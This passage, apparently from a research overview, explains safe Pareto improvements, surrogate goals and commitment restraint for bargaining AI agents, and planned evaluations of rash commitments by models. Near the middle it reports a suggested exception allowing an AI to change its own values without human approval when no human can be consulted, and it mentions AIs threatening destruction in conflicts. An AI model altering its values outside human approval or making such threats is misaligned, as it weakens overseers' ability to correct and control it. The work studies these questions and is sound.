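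In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues published conditions under which agents would each prefer to join an arrangement that guarantees each side at least as much as it would have received by conceding completely. If both have demanded 60 out of 100, each gets at least 40 instead of nothing. Roughly, agents can offer this fallback safely because it gives the other side no more than conceding would, so the other side gains nothing by holding out for it.

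The result depends on three assumptions:

- **Timing.** The agents commit independently of each other. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may survive without this, but DiGiovanni says it needs checking.
- **Beliefs.** An agent doesn't expect counterparts that stay out to bargain harder because it has joined.
- **Verification.** Each side can check how the other would have acted if the commitments had been different.

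The last assumption raises the same difficulty as Friendly's promise to Clippy. Such a promise might also have to meet either of two standards. "Participation independence" requires an agent to make the same demand as it would have if the counterpart had not joined. "Foreknowledge independence" requires it to make the same demand as it would have if it had known beforehand that the counterpart wouldn't join. Suppose an agent demands 60 whether or not the counterpart joins, but chose 60 only because it expected the counterpart to join, and would have chosen 50 if it had known the counterpart wouldn't. It meets the first standard but fails the second. DiGiovanni leaves open which standard counterparts would insist on.

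Some promises are easier to check. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that anyone watching the game can tell have been broken. One type is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. If an AI promises not to use a doomsday device and then uses it, everyone can see the violation. It is much harder to see whether an AI raised its demand because it expected a milder conflict.

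Both proposals may fail against an opponent that has already bound itself. The renegotiation clause applies only if the opponent has one too, so if the opponent locked in 80 percent without one, the agent plays its original strategy. A surrogate goal requires less of the opponent, which only has to prefer the threat that is easier to carry out. But it can't redirect the threat if the opponent has already bound itself to destroying the factory.

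### The danger of moving second

Commitment restraint and safe Pareto improvements can conflict. The April 2026 agenda warns against both crude early commitments and waiting too long. If a counterpart is harder to persuade to join once one side has moved, moving second could rule out the improvement altogether. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment.

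The reason is that the agent choosing the demands may not care about the tower. If an agent adopts the surrogate goal before it bargains, it cares about the tower and so has something to lose from the threats it will face. If it sets its demands first and plans to hand over to a successor that cares about the tower, it has little reason to fear threats against the tower and may demand too much.

An agent trained to put off every binding move would miss this opportunity. DiGiovanni's agenda calls only for avoiding commitments that would prevent a safe Pareto improvement later, and for deliberating before making any others. Developers can make the same mistake when they restrict an AI. In one of his examples, they forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then kills everyone who could approve a change, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests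 an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult a human.

### The Center's evaluations

The agenda's planned tests for rash commitments include cases where a user asks the model to make one. Other planned tests cover deliberation and whether current models fail to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help, misunderstand the idea, reason badly about the other side's incentives, or are overconfident about disputed questions.

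The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between agents that can delegate to other agents. Later tests would use existing environments such as Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of the board game Diplomacy. DiGiovanni wants to focus on clear mistakes, because training a model to bargain differently in general could have large unintended effects. He expects that these mistakes may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and is unsure how much researchers can learn from them about future systems.

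The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says the center has posted a brief report on its first evaluations, which looked at how willing models are to make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. The update doesn't give the results, and says very limited staff capacity is holding back the work. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, sets out a workflow for such tests, the next steps, and a rough standard for unambiguously bad behaviour. The agenda reports an informal finding that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material, though they help with some conceptual tasks.

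Testers could check whether a model's restraint survives by running the same negotiation against a counterpart that is still willing to talk and against one that has already committed to 60 percent.

### What an agent would need to meet to learn safe Pareto improvements

Accommodating partners settle before bargaining breaks down, so an agent that trains with them never uses its fallback. These partners also make no threats, so the reward would not keep the agent as willing to concede over the tower as over the factory. A surrogate goal works only if the agent is equally willing to concede over both.

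Training would have to include failed negotiations, but that wouldn't be enough. An agent rewarded for its own share would learn that it loses little from failure when it has the fallback, and would start asking for 60 instead of 50. To learn to keep its demand the same, it would need counterparts that can tell what it would have demanded without the fallback and that refuse to join if it now asks for more. Developers could imitate this by running each negotiation twice, with and without the fallback, and penalising any difference in the demand. The agent would also need to meet counterparts that never join, because it then has to rely on its original strategy.

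Developers could instead try to teach the idea through written material added to training data or to a model's prompt, as the agenda suggests. They would not have to build such unusual training partners, but it is unclear how far the lesson would generalize. In one of the papers on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list, June Hunter and colleagues strengthened particular traits in language models and measured how other traits changed. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produced different side effects, and no method of predicting them was clearly best. A model that had learned from examples to keep its demands unchanged might therefore change in other ways, including in how it answers an ultimatum.
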